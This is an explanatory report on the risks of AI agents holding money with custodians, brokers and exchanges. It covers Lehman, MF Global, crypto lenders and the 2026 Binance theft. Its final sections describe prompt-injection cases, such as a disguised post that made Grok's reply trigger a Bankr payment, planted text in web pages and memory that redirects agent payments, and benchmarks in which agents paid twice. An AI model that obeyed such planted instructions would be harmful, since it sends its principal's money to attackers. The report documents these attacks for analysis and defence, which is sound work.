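Under the cap, the amount at risk is 40% of the loan, so a client that borrows nothing risks nothing through reuse. Without a cap, all of the client's equity is at risk. The cap has no effect once the loan exceeds about 71% of the value of the client's assets, because 140% of the loan is then more than the assets are worth, but a client who has borrowed that much has little equity to lose.

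The example assumes that prices do not change, that payment is immediate, that the client gets back everything the broker did not reuse, and that the client can subtract its loan from its claim. If the client instead had to repay the full loan of 40 and then wait for 30% of the value of the reused securities, it would end with 20.8 under the cap. Without a cap, it would repay 10 more than it recovered. The example overstates the losses of American brokers' customers in one respect, because those customers share a pool of customer property ahead of ordinary creditors.

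The financial system reuses a very large amount of collateral, though estimates are rough. Singh estimated that in 2007 large banks had received $10 trillion of collateral that they had a right to reuse. The original owners had supplied about $3.4 trillion of it, so each dollar appeared in the banks' accounts about three times on average. By 2015 the total had fallen to $5.6 trillion and the average to 1.8 times. An earlier paper, *The (Sizable) Role of Rehypothecation in the Shadow Banking System* (Singh and Aitken, 2010), concluded that, counting reuse, lending outside ordinary banks had been at least 50% larger than previously documented.

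The total has since passed its old peak. Singh's more recent commentary, *Collateral velocity is disappearing behind a digital curtain*, puts it at $13 trillion, with a reuse rate near 2.0. Singh collects the data by hand, largely from footnotes in banks' accounts, which show only what is outstanding at the end of the day. JPMorgan confirmed that its figures miss loans on Kinexys, its digital asset platform, because these typically open in the morning and close in the afternoon. As collateral moves faster, clients will therefore learn less from published accounts about how much of it a broker has reused.

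### Lehman's clients in London

Lehman Brothers ran its main prime brokerage business through a London subsidiary, Lehman Brothers International (Europe), or LBIE. The administrators' last report, *LBIE Final Report October 2025* (Grant, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), describes how LBIE failed. LBIE relied on its American parent for cash. On September 15, 2008, the parent said it could make no more payments on LBIE's behalf, and LBIE entered administration, a British insolvency procedure, the same day. About 6,000 counterparties had live positions with it.

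That autumn, The Independent reported that hedge funds might have up to $70 billion in Lehman prime brokerage accounts, and that Lehman had reused an estimated $22 billion of their securities. The assets Lehman had not reused were stuck too, because the administrators had to establish who owned them before releasing them.

A week after Lehman's collapse, the High Court refused to order the return of one fund's assets, even though, as Aitken and Singh note, the fund's contract indicated that Lehman could not reuse them. In November the court dismissed an application from four American funds that wanted only more information about their securities, according to JD Supra's *Collateral Trapped Is Collateral Damage*. The Hedge Fund Journal's *Wrapping Up Lehman* (2009) reported that almost all of the prime brokerage clients' assets were still trapped nearly ten months after the failure.

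How long clients waited after that depended on what they had left with LBIE:

- **Securities in LBIE's own hands** came back soonest. The administrators returned or released $12.2 billion of client assets during 2009, according to PwC's *Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (in administration)*.
- **Securities that LBIE had placed with Lehman's American broker** took five years. LBIE had to settle with that broker's own bankruptcy trustee first. Clients received 100% of the agreed value in September 2013 and a total of 110% by June 2015.
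- **Cash that LBIE held for clients** was the subject of litigation until February 2012. LBIE had about half of it, some $1 billion, on deposit with a German affiliate that had failed as well. The first payment, of 23.2%, came in April 2013.
- **Unsecured claims**, which included claims for reused securities, paid nothing until November 2012, when creditors received 25.2%. They reached 100% in April 2014, and creditors later received interest.

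The administrators returned over £23 billion to clients. The administration ended on October 8, 2025, seventeen years after it began. A client who could wait eventually recovered far more than the 30% in the example above, but an unsecured creditor had received less than that after four years.

Many hedge funds could not wait. Oak Group, a medium-sized fund, had $22 million of shares it owned, $22 million of short positions and $16 million in cash, all at LBIE. Lehman had lent out all the shares Oak owned. The fund's strategy depended on holding both long and short positions, and its head, John James, said it would have gained about 6% in the six weeks after the collapse if it could have kept trading.

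### What the freeze did to hedge funds

Aragon and Strahan (2009), in *Hedge Funds as Liquidity Providers*, tested whether Oak Group's experience was typical. They had saved 102 copies of TASS, a commercial hedge fund database, between 2002 and 2009. The copy from August 2, 2008 listed the funds that named Lehman as prime broker shortly before it failed. Because TASS does not record fund failures directly, they treated a fund as liquidated if it stopped reporting its returns, an assumption that earlier research had found correct more than 90% of the time.

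Of the 77 funds that used Lehman, 45% stopped reporting in 2008, compared with 32% of funds that used other brokers. At the 32% rate, about ten fewer of Lehman's clients would have stopped. Part of the gap could be because Lehman's clients were already weaker, as they had earned 6% in 2007 while the other funds earned 12%.

Aragon and Strahan estimated how a fund's risk of failure varied with its returns, size, investor flows and strategy. After adjusting for these factors, they found that Lehman's clients were still about twice as likely to fail in 2008 as similar funds. Lehman's clients had been no more likely to fail in earlier years, so the kind of fund that chose Lehman is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the sample is small, and 61% of the database's 2008 entries named no prime broker.

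Bear Stearns, another large prime broker, collapsed in March 2008, but JPMorgan bought it before it went bankrupt. The failure rate among Bear's clients rose by about 40%, while the rate among Lehman's clients more than doubled. Aragon and Strahan say the increase was smaller at Bear because its clients could still use their accounts.

The freeze also affected investors who had never dealt with Lehman. When Lehman's clients owned 5% of a company's shares, the gap between the buying and selling price widened by about 4.5% more than for shares they did not own. The later version of the study, *Hedge funds as liquidity providers* (Aragon and Strahan, 2012), found that shares held by Lehman's clients remained harder to trade into early 2009. It found no similar effect after Bear Stearns failed.

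### MF Global and the limits of a rule

Singh argues that the American cap on reuse would not have been enough alone to protect Lehman's clients. LBIE appeared to have broken British rules on keeping clients' property separate, and a limit on reuse doesn't protect the clients of a broker that ignores the rules. Singh adds that most of these clients were professionals who had agreed to broad reuse and misjudged Lehman's credit. That is a fair point about the contracts, but it doesn't apply to a fund whose contract ruled out reuse and whose assets were frozen anyway.

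The failure of MF Global in 2011 supports Singh's argument about rules. MF Global was an American broker that handled futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Many of its customers were Midwestern farmers protecting themselves against falling crop prices. US rules required it to keep customers' money separate from its own.

Under its chief executive, Jon Corzine, MF Global had bought nearly $7 billion of European government debt, more than four and a half times its equity. According to the investigation findings that the court-appointed trustee, James Giddens, announced in 2012, customers rushed to withdraw money and trading partners unwound their deals within three days in late October 2011. The company's stress test had underestimated the cash it would need by $600 million to $1 billion, roughly the amount of customer money it used in its final days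 and never put back.

The shortfall opened on Wednesday, October 26, and grew until the company filed for bankruptcy the following Monday, according to the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which oversees the liquidation of failed American brokers. More than $105 billion in cash had moved in and out of the broker in its last week. By June 2012 the trustee put the shortfall at $1.6 billion, including $700 million that belonged to customers trading on foreign exchanges.

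An early payout brought MF Global customers to 72% of what they were owed, according to InvestmentNews' *MF Global clients get back 72 cents on the dollar*. The final distribution began on April 4, 2014, and brought the total to $6.7 billion for 26,000 customers (SIPC, 2014). By the time the case closed in February 2016, customers had received $6.9 billion, or 100% of their allowed claims (SIPC, *Customers See Full Assets Restored as MF Global Liquidation Ends*, 2016). SIPC presented this as evidence that the law works. The trustee was more guarded. MF Global Trustee's *Court Approves Closing of MF Global Inc. Estate* (2016) says that recovering the missing money took extensive litigation and that some of it was never recovered.

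MF Global is probably the closest precedent for a customer who lets an agent trade US futures through Coinbase, because the Coinbase subsidiary that offers those futures is registered as the same type of broker. The subsidiary's customers have stronger legal protection than Celsius's Earn customers had, but that protection depends on the broker obeying the rules even when it is most tempted to break them.

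### Lending without enough collateral

Hedge funds at Lehman had borrowed from their broker, but in the cryptocurrency failures of 2022 the customers were the lenders. They deposited coins with companies that promised interest, and those companies lent the coins to trading firms, often with too little collateral or none.

Three Arrows Capital, a hedge fund run from Singapore, was one of the largest borrowers. It had invested heavily in Luna, a token that became almost worthless in May 2022. As other prices fell, it stopped meeting margin calls, and a court in the British Virgin Islands ordered its liquidation on June 27. The fund owed about $3.5 billion to more than two dozen companies. Voyager Digital, an American app that held customers' coins, had lent it more than $650 million without collateral and filed for bankruptcy about a week after the liquidation order.

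Genesis, an American lender, had lent Three Arrows $2.36 billion. After selling the collateral, it was still more than $1 billion short. Its parent company, Digital Currency Group, gave it a $1.1 billion promissory note due in ten years. New York's attorney general later alleged that the two companies had used the note to conceal the loss. Genesis kept taking customers' money until November 2022, when the collapse of FTX led customers to request more withdrawals than Genesis could pay. It stopped withdrawals that month and filed for bankruptcy in January 2023.

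About 340,000 of the people affected had not chosen Genesis as a borrower. They had used Gemini Earn, a program at the exchange Gemini that passed their coins to Genesis. After eighteen months they got back nearly all of their coins, and they received the rest later. Genesis's other creditors began receiving payments in August 2024. Those who had lent dollars or stablecoins recovered 100%, while those who had lent bitcoin initially got back about 51% of their coins. The price of bitcoin had roughly tripled since the bankruptcy filing, so those coins were worth more in dollars than the full amount owed had been at the time of the filing.

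An agent comparing yields would have ranked Gemini Earn well above a bank account, but it could not have learned from the rate that the money depended on a hedge fund in Singapore.

### Profitable positions closed by force

Clients can also lose positions held on margin when no company involved has gone out of business. On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Within a day, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions across more than 1.6 million accounts, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Most belonged to traders who had run out of margin, but some exchanges, including Hyperliquid, also closed profitable positions.

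Perpetual futures are contracts with no expiry date in which one trader's gain is another's loss. When a losing trader's margin runs out, the exchange takes over the position and tries to close it in the market. If the price is too poor for the trader's margin to cover the loss, an insurance fund makes up the difference. If the fund can't cover it either, there is no money left to pay the winners, so the exchange closes some of their positions at a price the losers' margin can still cover. Exchanges call this auto-deleveraging, and their terms allow it.

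A trader who had simply bet on a fall in prices kept most of the gain and missed any further profit. A trader whose winning position protected another one could fare much worse. Suppose an agent has margin of 20 and uses futures to hold a long position worth 100 in one token, alongside a short position worth 100 in another. Both tokens fall by 30%, so the agent loses 30 on the long position, gains 30 on the short and still has 20. The exchange then closes the short position. If both tokens fall by another 20% of their starting price, the agent loses its entire margin, although the original pair would have lost nothing.

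An agent that notices it has lost a hedge could respond faster than a person, by cutting the remaining position or rebuilding the hedge at another exchange. But an agent that plans from its record of past orders, without checking its positions at the exchange, would keep treating the portfolio as balanced.

### Would a fast agent escape?

There is good evidence that customers can benefit from withdrawing their money early. The MF Global Trustee found no sound basis for reclaiming money that ordinary customers had withdrawn before the bankruptcy, so they kept it, while customers who stayed waited up to two and a half years to be repaid in full. The 90-day rule described in the previous section can still apply to customers of other kinds of company.

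Evidence also suggests that clients' withdrawals help bring brokers down, as at MF Global, and that they spread to firms that have not failed. Aitken and Singh tracked the collateral that brokers had received and could reuse. Between August and November 2008, it fell from $877 billion to $294 billion at Morgan Stanley and from $832 billion to $579 billion at Goldman Sachs, both of which survived with government support. Some of this decline came from falling prices and from funds reducing their borrowing, but many clients were also moving assets to accounts that a broker could not use.

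People caused all of these runs, which took days or weeks. Runs have since become faster, even without AI agents. Depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on one day in March 2023 and tried to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day.

The effect of AI agents is conjecture, but a simple example shows why their speed could matter. A solvent broker might owe clients 100 on demand and hold 30 in cash and 70 in assets, which it can sell at full value over a week or immediately at a 20% discount. If clients withdraw gradually over ten days, it can pay them all. If they all ask within an hour, it has only 86, made up of 30 in cash and 56 from selling the assets. The quickest clients recover everything, and the slowest, who are owed 14, get nothing. The rush causes this loss, but once other clients have started to withdraw, each client has good reason to hurry too.

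Agents might make such a rush more likely if many of them used the same few AI models and read the same news, since they could all reach the same conclusion at once. Someone who wanted to start a run could also plant a false report. But an agent that checked a rumor against a broker's accounts might be less likely to join a run than a frightened person. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger, and it probably depends on the instructions principals give.

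Fast reactions would help less at a traditional prime broker, where a client has to replace its loan before it can leave and the broker may need to recall securities from whoever has them. After Lehman collapsed, some funds prepared by borrowing from banks for fixed terms and moving spare assets out of their brokers' reach. Those precautions work only if the client takes them before any sign of trouble.

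A withdrawal from a cryptocurrency exchange can take minutes if the agent has permission to make one. Coinbase for Agents does not give agents that permission. An agent that spotted the warning signs could sell every coin in the portfolio, but the proceeds would stay at Coinbase until the customer logged in and moved them. The customer could choose a service that lets the agent withdraw, but anyone who took control of the agent might then be able to withdraw the money too.

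## Theft through the custodian's own signing systems

A custodian can also lose customers' money while it is solvent and nobody is rushing to withdraw. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes. Reuters' *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist* (2026) quoted Elliptic, a British firm that traces blockchain payments, calling this almost certainly the largest known theft of any kind. The thieves got Binance's own systems to sign the transfers and do not appear to have stolen any private keys.

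### How an exchange signs withdrawals

Customers expect withdrawals within minutes at any hour, and a large exchange receives too many requests for its staff to read each one. A single Binance wallet had sent 18.9 million transactions, according to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), a reconstruction from public blockchain records. Exchanges therefore keep some coins in hot wallets, which can sign without a person. They keep the rest in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline.

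A withdrawal from a hot wallet usually goes roughly as follows:

1. A customer, or an agent with the customer's permission, asks to withdraw. The exchange checks the login, the balance and any limits on the account.
2. The exchange's software writes a transaction with the receiving address and the amount.
3. Other software looks for sanctioned addresses, unusual amounts and similar warning signs.
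4. A signing service, which guards the private key, signs the transaction.
5. The exchange sends the signed transaction to the blockchain.

This arrangement protects the key well, since the key can stay in hardware that never releases it. But the signing service has to take requests from other software, and it often relies on that software for the earlier checks. A thief who can submit a transaction directly at step 4 skips those checks and still gets a valid signature.

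The exchange can make the signing service enforce its own rules, such as an hourly cap on outgoing funds. A low cap would limit the size of a theft, but it would also block honest customers on a day when many want to withdraw, which could start a panic.

The early evidence from Binance fits this pattern. Binance's October 30 *Security Incident Update* suggested that an attacker had used an engineer's laptop to submit unauthorized withdrawals, and reported no evidence of a leaked key. Binance had an interest in saying so, but TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* (2026), an analysis by an American blockchain-tracing company, also concluded that the evidence pointed to the hot wallets' signing infrastructure. Reuters reported that Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the transfers had not passed through the normal approval controls.

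### Five months inside Binance

Binance published its post-mortem on November 3. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) both describe a campaign that began in June. An engineer on Binance's wallet team, trying to install a popular AI coding tool, downloaded malware from a page he found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he worked on and who his colleagues were.

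In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a fictitious company contacted him on a recruitment platform. He went through several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Binance's security software did not detect the malware, and the attackers erased traces of the break-in.

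On October 20 they used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the signing service. Within four minutes, 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, had left five hot wallets.

Binance received an alert about these first transfers, which came to almost $400 million, and began to investigate. It then still held more than 90% of the money it would lose that evening. The attackers next took $1.4 billion in Bitcoin and, soon after, the contents of its largest Ethereum hot wallet. Greig reports that Binance lost time because it had to work out on the spot how to revoke the attackers' access and authorizations. Detection had failed in September and October, but on the night of the theft the bigger problem was that Binance had no way to stop the transfers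 quickly.

Binance also said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean break-in attempts in 2026. If that count is right, its defenses stopped most attempts, but that was not enough for a company whose hot wallets held billions of dollars. Binance has since rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, tightened controls on staff devices and the wallet service, and hired an outside security company to check its findings.

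### One signature for a whole wallet

Until May 2025, every transfer from a plain Ethereum address needed a separate signature from the address's key. A change to Ethereum called EIP-7702 then let the keyholder sign a standing instruction, known as a delegation, that places the address under the rules of a smart contract. This was meant to make tasks such as sending ten payments at once more convenient. Somewhat like a power of attorney, a delegation lets anyone authorized under the contract act for the address without a new signature from its key, until the keyholder signs another instruction to cancel it.

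The thieves got Binance's largest Ethereum hot wallet to sign a delegation to a contract that only they controlled. According to Donnelly, they then emptied the wallet in one transaction, taking about $2.53 billion in ether and 63 other tokens. With ordinary payments, they would have had to request a separate signature for each asset, and any of those requests might have attracted attention.

The delegation stayed in force after the wallet was empty. A second Binance account held USDC and could be controlled only through that wallet, so the thieves could use the wallet to take another $823 million. Donnelly also found that Binance's own operations kept sending money to the wallet after the thieves took control of it.

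On these figures, delegation accounts for a little over half of the loss. Tomlin (2026), in *How the Binance hack happened on-chain on Ethereum*, reports that the thieves used ordinary transfers for other Ethereum addresses, and Bitcoin has no equivalent of delegation. Without delegation, the thieves would probably have worked more slowly and Binance might have saved some of the money, but the thieves would still have controlled what went to the signing service.

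### Who took the money, and how much is frozen

TRM Labs attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group, within a day. It said it had "high confidence", based on blockchain records and other intelligence (Matthews, 2026, *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). Chainalysis, another tracing company, also thought the group was probably responsible (Associated Press, 2026, *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance*). The FBI blamed the same group that weekend (Markovic, 2026, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*). On November 2, Kim Yo Jong, a senior North Korean official, denied that the country was involved and called the accusation "absurd".

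If the FBI is right, customers and Binance have almost no chance of recovering money by suing the thieves. Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets as the thieves moved the funds.

Most recoverable funds are in stablecoins, because their issuers can block tokens at a given address. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), which relies on TRM for its timings, reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main sweep, and that Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Tether's freezes later totaled nearly $1.57 billion, according to Reuters.

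Binance first put the frozen amount at about $3 billion. By November 3, its figure was $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted, or 45% of what the thieves took, leaving about $3.5 billion. TRM estimated that the thieves still held $2.4 billion, which is lower because it counts only their ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. AFP's *How hackers pulled off the massive Binance breach* (2026) notes that freezing assets is not the same as recovering them, and even the frozen money may take a long time to come back.

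### Bybit and Bitget

TRM compared the Binance theft with an earlier one at Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, which lost about $1.5 billion on February 21, 2025. The FBI attributed that theft to TraderTraitor too. But Bybit's money was in a cold wallet, and several people had to approve any transfer from it.

Thieves took over the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the software that Bybit used to prepare its transfers, and altered the web page that Bybit's staff saw. The page showed a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets, and the staff believed they were approving it. The transaction they signed instead replaced the smart contract controlling the sending wallet with one that let the thieves empty it, which they did.

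Almost all of Bybit's loss was in ether and closely related tokens. Ben Zhou, its chief executive, said in April 2025 that only 3.84% of the stolen funds were frozen, against 45% at Binance. The difference comes more from which assets the two exchanges kept in the wallets than from how quickly anyone reacted.

Bitget, another exchange, lost $387 million in September 2026, about five weeks before the Binance theft. Donnelly writes that it happened "the same way" as at Binance, though that judgment came before Binance published its post-mortem. Bitget blamed North Korea, and AFP reports that Elliptic and Chainalysis traced some of the money stolen from Binance to the same pool of assets as Bitget's. If Donnelly is right about the method, Binance had several weeks' warning, but the thieves had probably already broken into one of its engineers' computers.

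At both Bybit and Binance, the thieves obtained valid signatures through the computers of wallet software developers. In each case, the most damaging signature gave away control of a wallet instead of making a payment. The main difference is that several people at Bybit approved the transaction after seeing a false description of it, while software at Binance signed without human review. Requiring a person to review every large transfer might have stopped the Binance theft, but only if that person could reliably see what the transaction would do.

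Cold storage also looks less safe after the Bybit case. Keeping a key offline prevents a thief from copying it over the internet, but the owner still has to use it sometimes, and relies on information from a connected computer to decide what to sign.

### A customer's limits did not apply

Suppose an agent had an account at Binance with a limit of $100 a day and permission to pay only three addresses. The exchange applies these rules at step 1 of a withdrawal, to requests made in the customer's name. The thieves took coins from the exchange's own hot wallets, which pool many customers' money, without making a request in any customer's name. Customers' displayed balances did not change. Strict limits and a careful agent therefore gave a customer no protection against this theft.

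Matthews quotes Kathryn Westmore of UK Finance, a British banking trade body, on the importance of people's devices. The day after the theft, Westmore also suggested that users' own security would have affected whether thieves targeted their wallets. The post-mortem does not support that, because the devices that mattered belonged to Binance's staff.

The same applies to Coinbase for Agents, whose isolated portfolios and payment caps restrict what the agent can do. Those settings would not restrict thieves who took control of Coinbase's signing systems in the same way. They are still worth having because they limit what a misled agent can do, which is a separate and probably more common danger.

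An agent wallet like Circle's is better protected against this theft, because a thief inside the provider's systems would have only one of the two key shares. Bybit's experience suggests that a thief could get around this protection. If the agent requests an ordinary payment and the provider's software prepares a different transaction, the user's share may help to sign it. An agent could decode the transaction and compare it with the payment it intended, more patiently than a person reading a small screen, but this works only if the decoding tool comes from a source that the thief hasn't compromised.

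Agents that run their own hot wallets have the same weakness as the exchange, on a small scale. The agent decides what to submit and the wallet signs it, so a thief who controls the agent doesn't need the key. Delegation makes this worse because signing a delegation moves no money, so a spending cap that counts only the money leaving a wallet could let it through.

### Restricted withdrawals

Binance suspended deposits and withdrawals after the theft. On October 30, it expected to resume withdrawals within 48 hours, and some withdrawals had resumed by November 2. IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) put customers' net withdrawals at $4.72 billion, about 3% of the $162.8 billion that Binance had in custody according to its 2025 annual report.

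Customers with other tokens had to wait, because Binance reopened withdrawals in stages as it completed security checks. *Binance Targets Nov. 13 Withdrawal Restart for Six Tokens* (Smith, 2026) reported on November 6 that Binance aimed to reopen withdrawals of six tokens, including Litecoin, on November 13, about two weeks after the theft.

No customer lost a balance during those weeks, but some could not use theirs outside Binance. An agent that had agreed to pay a supplier on November 5 with one of the suspended tokens would have missed the payment. If the token was still trading, the agent might have sold it at the market price for one that Binance had already released. An agent that reads the exchange's announcements would probably lose less time than one that waits for an error message before looking for another way to pay.

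The suspension of deposits could be more costly. Bitcoin fell to a six-week low of $76,368 after the theft, and ether fell by more than 3%. An agent with a leveraged position at Binance might have needed to add margin while deposits were suspended. The exchange could have closed the position at a loss, which a promise to replace stolen coins would not have covered.

Reacting quickly would not have helped an agent much. The transfers from Binance's hot wallets were visible on public blockchains as they happened, so an agent watching those wallets might have requested a withdrawal within seconds. But Binance pays withdrawals from the same hot wallets, and the thieves left exactly one ether in the largest Ethereum wallet.

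Markovic reported that customers who could not withdraw were also good targets for fraud. A message offering early access to a frozen balance looks plausible to an agent as much as to a person during a staged reopening.

### Whether the custodian can pay

Binance promised to cover all customer losses and said it had set aside about $6.34 billion of company funds. Its dedicated reserve for security breaches held only $1 billion in bitcoin, about a sixth of that, so the rest had to come from the company's other assets. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said these included more than $1 billion of SpaceX shares.

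After a theft, a custodian must replace the particular coins that are missing, because a customer who wants to withdraw ether cannot use shares instead. It may need to sell or borrow against other assets to buy the coins while prices are moving. Bybit replaced its missing ether in about three days with purchases and loans, including 40,000 ether lent by Bitget. Rivals would find it harder to help if thieves robbed several exchanges in the same month, or if the lenders feared they were next.

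The theft at Binance took about 4% of the assets in its custody. A loss of similar proportion would have bankrupted a custodian with little capital. Suppose a custodian holds $5 billion for customers, including $300 million in hot wallets, and has $50 million in capital. If thieves empty the hot wallets, the custodian has $4.75 billion left to meet $5 billion of claims and is insolvent.

If the law treats the remaining coins as the customers' property, customers should eventually get back about 95% of their holdings, before costs. They might recover a little more if issuers return frozen tokens. But the bankruptcy would probably lock up the $4.7 billion that the thieves didn't take, as Celsius's bankruptcy locked up the coins in its custody accounts for about a year.

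A custodian can try to avoid bankruptcy after a theft by spreading the loss across all its customers. Bitfinex, an exchange that lost about 120,000 bitcoin to thieves in August 2016, cut every customer's balance by 36%, including those of customers who held no bitcoin. It gave them tokens for the difference and redeemed the last of these eight months later, so customers who kept their tokens recovered the dollar value of their loss. An agent with money at an exchange that did the same would suddenly have about a third less to spend.

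## Mistaken and manipulated payments, and what can be undone

The Binance thieves made a custodian send money that no customer had requested. An agent can also send its principal's money to the wrong person, in which case the bank, exchange or blockchain receives a genuine request. Some of these payments are mistakes, and others happen because somebody has manipulated the agent. The chance of recovery depends less on the cause than on the payment system and who now has the money.

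### Lobstar Wilde's $300 gift

On February 22, 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 and instead sent him all 52,439,283 of its LOBSTAR tokens. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent with OpenClaw a few days earlier. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he gave it $50,000 worth of SOL, the Solana blockchain's own currency, and the goal of turning that into $1 million. He also gave it an account on the social network X. Strangers then created the LOBSTAR cryptocurrency as a joke and put 5% of the supply in the agent's wallet.

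The agent regularly sent small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for help on X. A user called Treasure David asked for 4 SOL, saying his uncle needed medical treatment. The agent made a transfer and replied with an insult and a link to the transaction.

Reports of the loss range from $250,000 to $442,000. ForkLog used the lower figure, which matches the agent's own post about giving away "a quarter million dollars". HodlFM reported that the tokens had a market value of $441,788 when they were transferred. Both figures are for the same number of tokens, but the price of a token only a few days old can change a great deal within hours.

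Nobody could have sold the tokens for either amount that afternoon. The recipient sold all of them within about fifteen minutes and raised about $40,000, because there were few buyers and each sale pushed the price down. HodlFM reported that the total value of all LOBSTAR tokens fell to around $600,000, then rebounded above $8 million as the story spread. SolanaFloor later valued the lost tokens at almost $550,000. The $40,000 is probably the best estimate of what Pash could have raised by selling at once. The higher figures partly reflect publicity created by the mistake.

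An X user called Branch suggested that the agent had meant to send about 52,439 tokens, worth roughly 4 SOL, and had misplaced the decimal point by three places. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers, and software has to place the decimal point. Branch's post said that USDC has nine decimal places and LOBSTAR six. USDC on Solana also has six, but SOL has nine, so an agent that confused SOL with LOBSTAR could have made an error of that size.

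According to SolanaFloor, Pash blamed memory loss. He said the agent's software crashed because a tool's name was too long, and the crash stopped the agent from saving its recent conversation. After a restart, the agent still had the files describing its personality and habits, but its memory no longer included the 52 million tokens it already owned. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, checked its balance, treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent it.

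Pash's explanation fits the evidence better, because the agent sent exactly what it held, and a misplaced decimal point would have produced that amount only by coincidence. But his account rests on his own word, and he built the agent. HodlFM noted that some people suspected a publicity stunt, which nobody has confirmed.

*“Uncle was pinched by a lobster” tricked out of 440,000 dollars* (Chloe, 2026) reported Pash's view that this was not prompt injection. The stranger openly asked for a gift, and the agent decided to make a small one, as it had done before. It then miscalculated how many tokens to send. A few lines of ordinary code could have prevented the mistake by subtracting the balance before the purchase from the balance after it.

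### A chatbot's reply becomes a payment order

In May 2026, an attacker manipulated a payment involving two AI systems without having to break into either. Grok is a chatbot that answers users publicly on X. Bankr runs a bot that trades and sends tokens when users ask it to in a post. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account got a wallet this way, although nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, managed it.

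On May 4 the attacker posted a disguised instruction, and Grok restated it in plain language in a public reply. Bankr's bot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB (a small cryptocurrency), worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. The attacker had earlier given the wallet a membership token that apparently widened its permissions at Bankr.

Bankr's rule works well enough for a person, who decides what to post. Grok posts replies to strangers all day, so anyone who could influence its wording had some control over its wallet. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said an earlier version of the bot had ignored Grok's replies to prevent this, but the team had left that protection out when it rewrote the software.

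0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had been returned. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* described the remaining 20% as disputed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* adds that the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after receiving them. The payment system had no way to force the attacker to return any of the money.

### How planted text leads to a payment

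Grok's reply resulted from prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. An agent looking for a data supplier might open a web page that contains a hidden instruction to pay a certain address. If the model follows that instruction, the agent calls its payment tool, and the payment looks like any other.

Mao and colleagues list several places where an attacker can plant such text, including news stories, social media posts, token names, notes attached to blockchain transactions and messages from other agents. Text that an agent saves in its long-term memory can affect payments weeks later, when they are hard to trace back to the original page.

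An attacker can also influence what an agent buys without touching the payment. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tested a shopping agent that used Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses signed records to show what a user has authorized. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model. Planted text changed the agent's product rankings every time, and the signatures remained valid, so a valid signature doesn't show that the agent's choice was free from manipulation.

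Newer models are better at resisting planted instructions. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes 20 trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude model operated a test wallet, with planted instructions in six of the ten tasks. Opus ignored most of them, but both models proposed a deposit to a fake service they had found in documentation. A separate check on the transaction stopped the deposit.

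Some attackers give the agent orders directly instead of planting text for it to read. According to HodlFM, in March 2025 someone broke into the control panel of a trading bot called aixbt and told it to send $106,200 in ether.

### How often agents misdirect money

Figures from real use are scarce. *Kore.ai survey says firms face unmanaged AI agent risk* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of more than 400 technology leaders at large American organizations, 79% of whom said they had needed to reverse something an AI agent did. Kore.ai, which sells software for running agents, asked about every kind of action, so many of these reversals may not have involved money.

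In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets of real USDC to buy data through x402 from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Each model attempted 80 payment tasks, for 960 runs in total. The models failed 175 runs, and in 119 of them, about one in eight of all runs, they made a payment or budget error. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the model had already bought, the model paid again in 52 of 108 cases.

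In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each received such a request for $0.001. Opus refused and bought the data elsewhere for $0.010, while Sonnet paid the same seller twice. Opus passed the task and Sonnet failed, but Opus spent $0.022 in total and Sonnet spent $0.013, so a principal who looked only at total spending would have preferred Sonnet.

Results varied widely between models. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed to trick the agent, while the weaker GPT-6 Luna passed two.

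Even a perfect score over 80 tasks is statistically consistent with a true error rate of up to about 4%. At that rate, an agent would make around 40 errors in 1,000 similar tasks. The real rate could also be much lower, especially with honest sellers, because Chen and colleagues built many of the tasks around traps. They ran each task once per model, and their company, BlockRun, operates the gateway that the models used.

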